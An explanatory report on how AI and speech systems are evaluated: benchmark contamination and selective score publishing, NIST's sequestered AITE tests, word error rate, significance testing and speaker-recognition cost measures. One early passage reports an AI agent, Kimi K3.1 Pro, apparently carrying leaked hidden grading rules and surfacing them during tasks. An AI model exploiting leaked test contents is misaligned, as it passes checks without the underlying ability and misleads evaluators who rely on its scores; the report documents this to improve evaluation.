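Baidu's model fell from first place to last. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one case it wrote out four HumanEval problems in their original order and kept the misspelling "examble". The model appears to have been trained on a copy of the test file rather than on scattered blog posts, but this doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu deliberately put the file in the training data.

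The adjusted score is not an estimate of true ability, because a model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. The matching rule also misses some leaks and flags some questions that did not leak. HumanEval+ is an extended version of HumanEval, yet Baidu's model reproduced only 6% of it, probably because many of the reference solutions differ. For all four models, the rule flagged about 13% of WinoGrande, whose questions come in near-identical pairs, so a model can write the second by altering the first. Neither kind of error comes close to explaining the gap between 96% and 9% on HumanEval.

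Evaluators can also look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which popular model families such as Mistral were up to 13% less accurate on an unpublished equivalent of GSM8K. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeated an experiment that altered 89 familiar programming tasks. The AI agent Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded on 84% of attempts at the originals and 68% at the altered versions. Such a drop could come from tuning as well as memorisation, and some of the altered tasks may have been harder.

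The same study found signs that grading rules had leaked. Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the instructions did not mention the permitted range of each voice. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked. An automatic judge also found what appeared to be hidden rules in the model's output during normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version. This evidence is weaker than word-for-word copying, because a capable model might guess some sensible rules, but it seems unlikely to guess four exact ranges.

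### Choosing the best score

Even a test with constantly changing questions can mislead if companies can choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

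Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that a sample of the site's live contests from early 2025 included 27 unreleased models from Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google.

To measure the benefit of this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. But a company that can discard the lower score still ranks higher. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

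Access to the site's data also mattered. Singh and colleagues trained models on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Companies that had more models on the site, and whose models were shown more often, could collect more of this data.

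Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site. They recommended publishing every score and limiting how many versions a company can test privately, perhaps to three at a time. TREC already publishes every result it receives, and TRECVID limits the number of runs.

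### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies sequestering to current AI models. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a useful task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do that task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

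NIST (2026) says in its road map that it will publish a leaderboard showing each model's name, the dataset, the task, the score and its uncertainty. The *AITE Overview* adds that NIST will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations behind them. If NIST does this, companies will not be able to hide bad scores as they could on Chatbot Arena.

The road map has four phases but no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part:

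1. NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it works out how to handle outside partners.
2. It accepts a small number of each and tries a wider range of tasks and evaluation methods.
3. It accepts a large number and scales up the testing.
4. It keeps growing and adapts the tests to new needs.

Eventually NIST wants hundreds of tests and full automation. It started with three tests and one model, and opened the evaluation period in August, as NIST had scheduled. In the middle of that month, NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

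| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Measure | Score (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimate how likely an image is to show no dot, one dot or two (quantum dots are tiny structures that trap electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome variant curation | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA data | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
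| Public safety events | Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

These results show that the testing system works, but they provide little evidence about AI in general. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on other tasks and data.

### The cost of keeping tests secret

Example Model 1 scored slightly below 0.50 on the genome questions, which is odd because always giving the same answer would score 0.50, as would random guessing on average. The gap is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The model may have misread some feature of the images, or there may be a mistake in the questions, the labels or the program that reads the model's answers. NIST says the labels come from several sequencing technologies and that experts confirmed them, but for this dataset an expert made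 only spot checks.

A sequestered test depends much more on the care and honesty of whoever runs it, because outsiders cannot inspect the test items for mistakes. In the 1992 test of spoken questions about flights, by contrast, teams could challenge mistakes, many of which would probably have stayed in the official results otherwise.

The older campaigns could release the answers because each round used new material. AITE is meant to test many models on the same data, so publishing the items would ruin the test for later entrants. *M-GATE*, a translation benchmark with a private test set, releases a few examples that are not in the live test. Outsiders can see from these what the questions look like, but they can't check the real ones for errors. NIST could go further by letting independent experts check a sample of the real questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing each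 dataset after retiring it.

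## Speech recognition tests and the word error rate

In the speech recognition tests, teams sent NIST thousands of lines of transcripts, and the score was nearly always the word error rate. This measure is easy to explain, and sponsors relied on it for decades, but it depends on many small decisions about how to compare two texts.

### Counting the edits

Written as a formula, the word error rate (WER) is:

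WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose a traveller says "show me flights from Boston to Denver" and the recogniser prints "show me the flight from Austin to Denver". A scoring program would line them up like this:

| Reference | show | me | | flights | from | Boston | to | Denver |
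|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | show | me | the | flight | from | Austin | to | Denver |
| Edit | | | insertion | substitution | | substitution | | |

Two substitutions and one insertion over seven words give a word error rate of 3/7, or 43%. Because insertions count as errors, a system that outputs many extra words can score above 100%.

A person can line up two short sentences by eye, but a program needs a rule. The usual one is to find the fewest edits that turn the reference into the output. Checking every possible alignment would take far too long, so the program builds the answer from shorter pieces. Let C(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first i words of the reference into the first j words of the output. It equals the smallest of these:

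- C(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a reference word
- C(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts an output word
- C(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two words differ

The program starts from two empty texts and fills in a table of these values until it reaches the full sentences. Sometimes there is a tie. In the example, the program can turn "show me flights" into "show me the flight" in two edits either by inserting "the" and changing "flights" to "flight", or by changing "flights" to "the" and inserting "flight".

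The score is the same either way, but the second alignment would mislead a developer who wanted to know which words the system confuses. In *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, Fisher and Fiscus describe NIST's work on aligning words by how similar they sound, which should pair "flights" with "flight". *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) proposes another method and reports improvements across several models and languages.

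NIST's scoring program, sclite, aligns the output with the reference by giving each insertion or deletion a weight of 3 and each substitution a weight of 4, then choosing the alignment with the lowest total. That alignment usually has the fewest errors, but not always. Suppose the reference is "a b c d e" and the output is "d e f g h". Five substitutions would total 20. Deleting three words, keeping "d e" and inserting three words would total only 18, so sclite would count six errors instead of five.

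The alignment can also make a very bad recogniser look better than it is, because some of its wrong output lines up with the reference by chance. Pallett describes simulations of this by Melvyn Hunt, a researcher in Ottawa. In the worst case, the simulated system dropped 26.9% of the words and added as many extra words as there were in the reference. The scoring method counted only 0.16% deletions and 73.2% insertions, because it had paired many of the missing and extra words as substitutions. On these figures, the measured total error rate was about 154%, compared with a true rate of 181%. For a system that got 96% of words right, the method was almost exactly correct.

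Marking when each word started and ended in the recordings would have reduced this bias, but the organisers decided that the benefit was too small to justify the cost. That seems reasonable, since the bias mattered most for systems too poor to be useful.

### Harmless and ruinous mistakes

A more serious weakness is that every word counts the same. The traveller would hardly notice the extra "the" or the missing "s", but "Austin" would bring up flights from the wrong city. A system that got only the city wrong would have an error rate of 1/7, or 14%. One that got the city right but printed "the flight" would be much more useful, yet its error rate would be 2/7, or 29%.

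The organisers knew from early on that the word error rate counted mistakes that did not change the meaning. In 1988 a missing "the" typically accounted for a large share of good systems' mistakes, and most of these omissions left the meaning intact. The scoring software could count the sentences in which this was the only error, but Pallett allowed such figures only as a supplement to the basic results. The air-travel tests avoided the problem by also scoring whether a system answered the query correctly.

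Researchers have suggested many alternatives to the word error rate. NIST's scoring program can give each word its own weight. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, proposed treating each word as an item to retrieve and measuring precision and recall. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, say most researchers would like a measure that gives "Tuesday" more weight than "of", but have struggled to agree on one that works for every application.

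Giving every word equal weight is crude, but it avoids disputes over the weights in a public test. A dictation company and an intelligence agency care about different words, and a committee of competing laboratories might never agree on how much each word should count.

### What counts as a mistake

Even with equal weights, scorers have to decide when two words match. Pallett's strict rules for the June 1988 test counted a substitution and an insertion if the speaker said "isn't" and the system printed "is not". They also counted "max" for "maximum" as an error. Systems had to run once with a grammar that limited which words could follow one another and once without. Confusing words that sound alike counted as an error only in the run with the grammar, because without it a system had little basis for choosing between them.

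Later rules were more lenient when human transcribers were also unsure what a speaker had said. If a speaker ran two words together, the reference could list both "what are" and "what're", and NIST's program would accept either. If a speaker mumbled "the" so quietly that it might not have been there, the reference could make the word optional, and leaving it out would not count as an error.

Hesitations and half-finished words needed their own scoring rules. For a test of telephone speech in March 2000, NIST (2000) used a list that mapped different spellings of words such as "uh-huh" to a single form and replaced all hesitation words with one marker. An option in NIST's software accepts a word fragment if its letters match the start of the corresponding word in the other transcript.

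When two people talk at once, there is no single order in which to align their words. For years NIST left these stretches out of the score. The omission made little difference for news or read sentences, but people in meetings interrupt each other so often that the rule would have excluded a very large part of the recordings. NIST later extended its alignment method to handle several speakers at once.

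The teams could also challenge the reference transcripts. In the 1993 *Wall Street Journal* tests, six sites asked for changes to 151 different sentences, and NIST revised 83 of them. According to Pallett and colleagues, most of the revisions concerned words with more than one acceptable form, and the rest corrected simple transcription errors.

In that year's air-travel test, a microphone left open during one recording picked up quiet remarks by the experimenter. The transcriber had marked these as unintelligible, so systems that tried to transcribe them were penalized for extra words. After several teams objected, NIST had the remarks fully transcribed, but most systems did just as badly because they were now penalized for wrong and missing words.

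The written form of a transcript can also change its score substantially. KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022) gives the example of a system that mishears a request to wake someone up at 8:25. With the time spelled out, the reference has nine words and the system makes three mistakes, an error rate of 33%. Written with "8:25 AM" and a full stop, the same reference has seven items and the error rate is 43%. To avoid this, evaluators convert both texts to a common format before scoring. They typically remove "uh" and "um", spell out numbers and merge British and American spellings. Evaluators who use different rules can get different scores from the same output, so it mattered that NIST scored every team with the same software.

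### Testing whether two systems differ

If one system has an error rate of 10.2% and another has 10.6% on the same recordings, the gap might reflect a real difference between them or just chance results on a few sentences.

In connected speech, a recogniser that gets one word wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too. Standard statistical tests, however, often assume that errors are independent. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, proposed a matched-pairs test that avoids this assumption, and NIST adopted it.

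The test divides the speech into segments, so that mistakes in one segment have little effect on the next. A segment can be a whole sentence, or a shorter stretch between words that both systems got right. For each segment, the tester subtracts the second system's errors from the first system's. If the systems are equally good, these differences should average out at about zero. The test compares the actual average with the amount of variation that chance would produce:

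z = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of segments. Suppose that over 100 segments the first system makes an average of 0.5 more errors per segment than the second, with a standard deviation of 2. Then s/√n is 2/10, or 0.2, and z is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If the two systems were equally good, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 1.2% of the time. This is below the usual threshold of 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so the difference is statistically significant. With only 60 segments, the same average and standard deviation would give a z of 1.94, just below 1.96.

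Pairing the two systems' results sentence by sentence makes this test much more sensitive than comparing two separate averages. Some sentences are hard for every system, and subtracting one system's errors from the other's removes most of that shared difficulty.

A statistically significant result on 200 sentences can still depend on who read them. The main 1993 test used 20 sentences from each of ten people. Every system had unusually high error rates on three of the ten, who all spoke quickly, at 165 to 175 words a minute compared with 115 to 145 for the rest. Another ten people might have included no fast talkers, and a system that was good at fast speech would have lost its advantage. NIST also used statistical tests that compare results speaker by speaker, but these need more than ten speakers to detect small differences. Pallett and colleagues concluded that larger test sets would have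 been more informative.

Picking out a single significant result from a large table is also risky. The required 1993 test covered eleven systems, which makes 55 pairs. Even if all the systems had been equally good, a 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" differences on average.

### From naval queries to meetings

Error rates fell quickly on each new kind of speech, and DARPA and the Defense Department then moved on to a harder one. The table shows some of the best results near the beginning and end of each stage. The Resource Management and early Switchboard figures come from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), and most of the others come from NIST's reports.

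| Task | Kind of speech | Earlier error rate | Later error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read queries to a naval database | about 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Read newspaper sentences | about 17% (February 1992) | 4.9% (November 1993) |
| *Wall Street Journal*, larger vocabulary | Read newspaper sentences | 33% to 38% (February 1992) | 11.7% (November 1993) |
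| Switchboard | Telephone calls between strangers | about 67% (1994) | about 40% (1996) |
| Broadcast News | Radio and television news | 16.2% (1997) | 13.5% (1998) |

These figures measure progress only roughly, because the test sentences changed from year to year and teams had more training data later on. The starting error rate for the *Wall Street Journal* was also artificially high, since Pallett's 1992 figures come from the rushed dry run. The 4.9% is from a system that could use any training data and language model, whereas the best system under the standard conditions had an error rate of 8.7%. Still, the improvement is too large for any one of these factors to explain.

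As with Harpy, the low error rate on Resource Management owed a lot to the grammar, which left a recogniser with about 60 plausible choices for each word. Without the grammar, the best published error rate was 17%.

There were also few mistakes left to compare systems by. One Resource Management test had 300 sentences and 2,561 words. A system with a 3.6% error rate would make about 92 mistakes on a test of that size, and one with a 3.2% error rate would make only about ten fewer.

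The *Wall Street Journal* sentences were more varied, but people were still reading them aloud. In 1993 BBN tried its recogniser on journalists who made up sentences as they dictated. The error rate was 24.7%, compared with 14.2% on read sentences, and adapting the system to dictation reduced this only to 19.1%. By 1995, when the test had expanded to other business publications and an unlimited vocabulary, the best system had an error rate of 6.6% with a good microphone close to the speaker's mouth.

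Switchboard, a collection of about 2,400 telephone conversations, was harder again. In each one, strangers talked about a set topic, such as credit cards. At the error rates of the mid-1990s, the transcripts were often nonsense. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from CallHome, a similar collection of calls between friends and relatives. A recogniser transcribed "I left the portable phone upstairs last night" as "I love to portable form of stores last night". The error rate for the whole utterance was 77%.

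Lippmann reports an experiment by Mitch Weintraub that separated the effect of speaking style from that of the words. People held conversations like those in Switchboard and later read the transcripts aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings. Reading aloud removes much of what makes everyday speech hard for machines, so a good score on read sentences was weak evidence that a system could recognize conversation.

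The March 2000 test used both Switchboard and CallHome calls. The best single system, from Cambridge University, had an error rate of 25.4%, and the worst of the main systems had 49.1%. NIST lowered the rate to 25.1% by combining the output of several systems. AT&T and BBN found faults in their systems after the first results came out and sent in corrected runs. NIST published these but kept the original runs in the release with "bug" in their names.

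Broadcast News introduced recordings that had not been made for a test. According to NIST's *1999 Broadcast News Recognition Evaluation*, the difficulties included spontaneous speech, non-native speakers, poor sound and background noise. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest error rate of 13.5% for systems with no time limit, and 16.1% in a separate contest for systems that took less than ten times the length of the recording.

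NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series began in 2002 with news, telephone calls and meetings, and from 2005 to 2009 it concentrated on meetings in English. Meetings have most of the difficulties of earlier tests, plus distant microphones and people talking over each other. The series also went beyond the word error rate by testing whether systems could work out who was speaking, because a transcript of a meeting is hard to use without names.

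### People and machines

Falling error rates showed that the machines were improving, but not how far they had to go. Lippmann, a researcher at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, collected earlier studies in which people had transcribed the same or similar recordings:

| Material | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings with a mistake) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Spoken letters | 5% | 1.6% |
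| Resource Management, with grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, good microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| *Wall Street Journal* with loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Switchboard | 43% | 4% |

Machines often made more than ten times as many mistakes as people. The gap in percentage points was especially large in difficult conditions. On business news, switching to a cheap microphone raised the human error rate by less than half a percentage point and the machine error rate by more than 17 points.

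The human error rates vary in quality. The one for Resource Management comes from a single listener, who missed three words. For business news, Lippmann used a majority vote among three listeners, which lowered the error rate to 0.5% from an individual average of 1.9% across all the microphones. The experimenters also corrected the spelling of names such as "Fannie Mae". The Switchboard figure comes from court reporters and temporary workers who had transcribed the calls. Linguists and speech scientists checked more than 14,000 of their words by listening repeatedly and voting on difficult passages, and found an error rate of 4%.

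Some of these choices favoured the people, but Lippmann also favoured the machines by taking the best result on each task, although no single system could have achieved them all. The individual listeners' error rate of 1.9% on business news was still far below the machine's error rates, so the method of measurement doesn't explain the gap.

Lippmann's review also bears on Pierce's 1969 argument that people use their knowledge of language to fill in what they don't hear. Listeners in one experiment heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" and got 2% of the key words wrong. Machines without a grammar got 17% wrong on Resource Management, which had a vocabulary of about the same size. People could therefore recognise clear speech very well with little help from meaning, and machines needed to get much better at recognising the sounds themselves.

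Context still mattered for natural conversation. In an older study, listeners got about 45% of the words wrong when they heard only 0.3 seconds of a conversation, and about 5% wrong when they heard two seconds. Pierce was right that context helps, but these listeners needed only a few words of it, whereas he thought a machine would need general intelligence.

### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser had reached human parity on conversational speech, based on NIST's telephone test from March 2000. To measure human performance, the company put the recordings through its ordinary transcription service, in which one professional typed a transcript and another listened again and corrected it. Microsoft scored these transcripts the same way as the recogniser's.

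Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on the CallHome calls. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%. A few months later IBM repeated the human test with several transcribers and an extra round of checking. Its best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that standard Microsoft's system had not reached human parity, and the gap on CallHome was large. In August 2017 Microsoft reported 5.1% on Switchboard with a new system.

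"Human parity" thus depended on how carefully the humans worked. The 4% error rate that Lippmann had reported would have been even harder to match, although it came from different calls. Professional transcribers may also have been marked wrong for leaving out repeated words and false starts, which customers usually don't want in a transcript.

The test was also 16 years old by then. NIST had released the reference transcripts along with the results, so developers had been able to try new ideas on the same calls for years. This tuning probably gave the machines an advantage over the human transcribers, though that doesn't mean Microsoft or IBM trained on the reference transcripts.

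Machines matched people on the word error rate, but according to KDnuggets, they fell behind again on the same material when evaluators scored the written form, including capital letters, punctuation and numbers.

The progress was still real. The best system in 2000 got about a quarter of the words in these calls wrong. Later systems were at least close to professional transcribers on Switchboard, which almost nobody would have predicted from Lippmann's figures.

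### Speech tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the best systems made very few mistakes on clearly read English. The January 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook lists rough error rates that researchers had reported around 2023 and 2024:

| Material | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, "clean" half | 1.4% |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks, "other" half | 2.6% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 5.8% |
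| CallHome telephone calls | 11% |
| AMI business meetings | 11% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties with distant microphones | 25.5% |
| Vietnamese read aloud | 39.8% |
| Bengali read aloud | 50% |
| Swahili read aloud | 51.2% |

The Switchboard and CallHome figures are no better than Microsoft's from 2016, and other systems had beaten the Switchboard figure by 2017, so the best systems probably do better on telephone calls than the table shows. The gap between audiobooks and dinner parties is much too large for this to explain.

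The LibriSpeech figure of 1.4% is for the "clean" half of the collection, which contains the speakers an earlier system recognised with fewer errors. To divide the collection, its creators ran a recogniser trained on the *Wall Street Journal* over all the speakers, then put those with lower error rates in "clean" and the rest in "other".

Public leaderboards now provide much of the comparison between systems. The Open ASR Leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, averages word error rates over several English test sets. In July 2025 the leading model, Canary-Qwen-2.5B from the chipmaker NVIDIA, averaged about 5.6%. The leaderboard covers far more systems than NIST's tests did, and anyone can repeat the scoring. But like other public benchmarks, it is open to contamination and tuning. LibriSpeech is particularly exposed because its speakers read out-of-copyright books whose text is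 widely available online.

An average can also hide failures that matter to particular users. A system with an excellent score on audiobooks may be useless to a Swahili speaker. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google warned in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that systems with impressive benchmark results still struggled to work well across different uses.

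After the meeting series, NIST continued testing difficult speech with its *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations*, which focused on some of the worst recording conditions. These began with a pilot in 2017, and the first formal round followed in 2019. NIST still gives away its scoring software, so developers can score new models with the tools it used in its own tests.

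## Speaker and language recognition tests: scoring yes-or-no decisions

A decision about who is speaking is either right or wrong, so NIST needed a different measure from the word error rate, which reflects that a transcript can be partly right. According to *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024), the series began in 1996 with 10 systems and 4,000 trials. NIST has held about 20 rounds, and recent ones typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of trials.

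In each trial, a system receives a sample of a known person's voice and a second recording, and has to decide whether the same person is speaking in both. The recordings contain different words, so the system can't compare two versions of the same phrase. A trial is a *target trial* if the known person is speaking in the second recording, and a *non-target trial* if not. For years, systems had to return a yes or no for each trial, plus a confidence score.

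Teams run their systems on their own computers, so NIST had to trust them to follow the 2024 rule against listening to the test recordings.

### Misses and false alarms

A system can make two kinds of mistake. A *miss* is a no in a target trial, and a *false alarm* is a yes in a non-target trial. The miss rate is the share of target trials the system gets wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-target trials it gets wrong.

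The system outputs yes when a trial's score is above a chosen threshold. If every target trial scored higher than every non-target trial, a threshold between the two groups would prevent all mistakes. Gonzalez-Rodriguez (2014) explains in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems* that the groups overlap in practice. Illness, emotion, noise or a different telephone can change how a person sounds.

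Suppose five target trials score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and five non-target trials score 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 40% |
| 4.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 6.5 | 40% | 0% |

The system is the same in every row. Its two error rates are equal at 20%, which is called the *equal error rate*.

### The detection error trade-off curve

Researchers used to show this trade-off by plotting correct detections against false alarms on ordinary scales. On such a graph, the curves of good systems bunch together in one corner. Halving false alarms from 2% to 1% moves the curve by only a hundredth of the length of the axis.

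*The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) introduced a graph of misses against false alarms, so lower is better on both axes. The graph spreads out low error rates by converting each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution (a bell curve). An error rate of 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1, 2.3% about −2 and 0.13% about −3, so 16% is about as far from 2.3% on the graph as 2.3% is from 0.13%.

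The conversion also tends to make the curves straight. Suppose the scores in both kinds of trial follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average is u₁ for target trials and u₀ for non-target trials. With a threshold of c:

- z(miss rate) = c − u₁
- z(false-alarm rate) = u₀ − c

The two add up to u₀ − u₁ at every threshold, so raising the threshold moves the system along a straight line, with more misses and fewer false alarms. If the averages are three standard deviations apart, the system can have 16% misses with 2.3% false alarms, or 50% misses with 0.13% false alarms. A better system has averages further apart, which puts its line closer to the lower left corner.

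Martin and colleagues found that real curves were usually close to straight over much of their length. The slope depends on the relative spread of the two groups of scores, so one system's curve can cross another's.

### The detection cost

When curves cross, the better system depends on the threshold, so a ranking needs a single number. The equal error rate is simple, but NIST was more interested in uses where false alarms must be much rarer than misses. Przybocki, Martin and Le (2006), in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*, give its main measure, the detection cost:

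C = Cmiss × Pmiss × Ptarget + Cfa × Pfa × (1 − Ptarget)

Pmiss and Pfa are the two error rates, and Cmiss and Cfa are the costs of one miss and one false alarm. Ptarget is how often the person is expected to be speaking. In 2006 NIST set the costs at 10 and 1 and the target rate at 1%. A system with 10% misses and 2% false alarms would then have a cost of:

C = 10 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0298

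To make this cost easier to interpret, NIST divides it by the cost of the better of two trivial systems. One that always outputs "no" misses every target and has a cost of 0.1, while one that always outputs "yes" has a cost of 0.99. Dividing 0.0298 by 0.1 gives a score of 0.298. A score of 1 means the system is no more useful than one that always outputs "no".

The 1% describes an imagined use of the technology and does not have to match the test data. In the 2021 audio test, for example, about 2% of trials were target trials.

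### How the costs can reverse a ranking

When always saying no is the cheaper trivial system, the divided cost simplifies to:

Pmiss + β × Pfa, where β = (Cfa / Cmiss) × (1 − Ptarget) / Ptarget

Under the 2006 settings β was 9.9, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as 9.9 points of misses. NIST (2024) set both error costs at 1 in its latest plan and averaged the results for target rates of 1% and 0.5%. These rates give β values of 99 and 199, so false alarms count far more heavily.

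Suppose two systems can each use either a lenient or a strict threshold:

| System and threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost under 2006 settings | Cost under 2024 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 10% | 2% | 0.298 | 3.080 |
| A, strict | 60% | 0.1% | 0.610 | 0.749 |
| B, lenient | 20% | 2% | 0.398 | 3.180 |
| B, strict | 35% | 0.1% | 0.360 | 0.499 |

With each system at its better threshold, A wins under the 2006 settings and B wins under the 2024 settings.

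In a set of 10,000 telephone calls, 100 of them from a wanted person, A would find 90 of those 100 with its lenient threshold but also flag 198 others. B, with its strict threshold, would find only 65 but flag about 10 others, so its precision would be much higher. An agency most concerned about missing calls might choose A, while one with few people to check the flagged calls might choose B.

The sponsor's priorities are therefore part of the measure. According to Gonzalez-Rodriguez, NIST planned each round by balancing participants' suggestions against its sponsors' priorities. The settings have changed several times, so a cost of 0.3 in one round can mean something quite different from 0.3 in another. The 2021 round used target rates of 1% and 5%, while *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) gives a single rate of 5% for a related test on telephone speech.

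### Actual and minimum cost

Teams had to choose a threshold without seeing the answers, and the *actual cost* is the cost of the decisions made with that threshold. NIST can also use the answers to calculate the *minimum cost*, the lowest that any threshold would have given. A large gap between the two costs means that the system separates speakers better than its actual cost indicates. Gonzalez-Rodriguez calls the choice of threshold perhaps the most critical part of a submission.

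In the 2021 and 2024 rounds, NIST applied the thresholds itself. Systems had to return the logarithm of a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the recording would be if the target person were speaking than if someone else were. Saying yes is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

Cmiss × Ptarget × likelihood if target > Cfa × (1 − Ptarget) × likelihood if not

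Rearranging this shows that the system should say yes when the ratio is greater than β. With equal costs and a 1% target rate, the recording must be more than 99 times as probable if the target is speaking as if someone else is.

A system is *well calibrated* if its ratios are accurate enough for this rule to work. Multiplying every ratio by 100 would leave the trials in the same order, so the curve and the minimum cost would not change. But many more non-target trials would pass the threshold, and the actual cost would rise.

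A team from Johns Hopkins University and MIT had a calibration problem in the 2024 round. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of calibrating one of their systems. The team had development recordings from 20 speakers in the new collection. When they used all 20 both to adapt the system and to calibrate its scores, the minimum cost on the real test was 0.379 but the actual cost was 1.04, slightly worse than always answering no.

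The system had already adapted to those voices, so its development scores were a poor guide to how it would score on new voices. When the team instead split the speakers into two groups, adapting on one and calibrating on the other, the actual cost fell to 0.395, while the minimum cost hardly changed, at 0.374. The team learned this only after the test. It had submitted a mixture of the two methods because it didn't know which would work best, and that mixture had an actual cost of 0.457.

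Actual cost still tests calibration only at the thresholds the organiser cares about. In 2006 NIST invited teams to submit likelihood ratios for a broader measure that does not depend on a particular use:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/s) over target trials + average of log₂(1 + s) over non-target trials]

Here s is the likelihood ratio. A system that always returns 1, meaning the evidence favours neither answer, scores 1. In a target trial, a ratio of 1,000 adds almost nothing to the sum in the first average, but a ratio of 1/1,000 adds about 10. The measure therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is useful for comparing systems with many possible uses, but a sponsor with one use in mind would still want the detection cost.

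### Progress in speaker recognition

Public reports on this series contain less about individual teams than TREC's do. Przybocki and colleagues say the community chose not to identify winners and losers so that teams could try risky methods without fear of embarrassment. Under the 2024 rules, teams could publish their own results but needed another team's consent to name it in a public comparison. NIST's charts omit team names. This anonymity may encourage experiments, but outsiders often have to rely on what teams publish about themselves.

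The best system in 2005 had about half the equal error rate of the best one in 2004 and, at a 10% miss rate, about one-fifteenth as many false alarms. To check whether the new test was just easier, a couple of teams ran their 2004 systems on the 2005 data. These systems did slightly better than before, but the difference explained only a small part of the improvement. The check covered few systems, but it is much more direct than comparing scores from different tests.

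Progress had been uneven before that. On landline calls, the best results changed little from 1998 to 2001, and performance on several tasks fell when NIST introduced harder recordings. In the collection used from 2004, the two recordings in a target trial always came from different telephone numbers, whereas in the older data they sometimes came from the same telephone, which made the speaker easier to recognise.

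For the 2021 round, NIST used telephone calls and videos from speakers of Cantonese, English and Mandarin. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best systems had costs more than 44% below the NIST baseline's. To estimate the uncertainty, NIST repeatedly drew random samples of the speakers and recalculated each team's cost. The best audio system was significantly better than all the others, but the next three were too close to separate.

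### Changes of channel and language

A system may have to compare a voice from a telephone call with one from a video, or a person speaking English with the same person speaking Arabic. In 2021, a leading system did worse when the two recordings differed in source or language, though the difference in language had only a small effect at the low false-alarm rates NIST cared about most.

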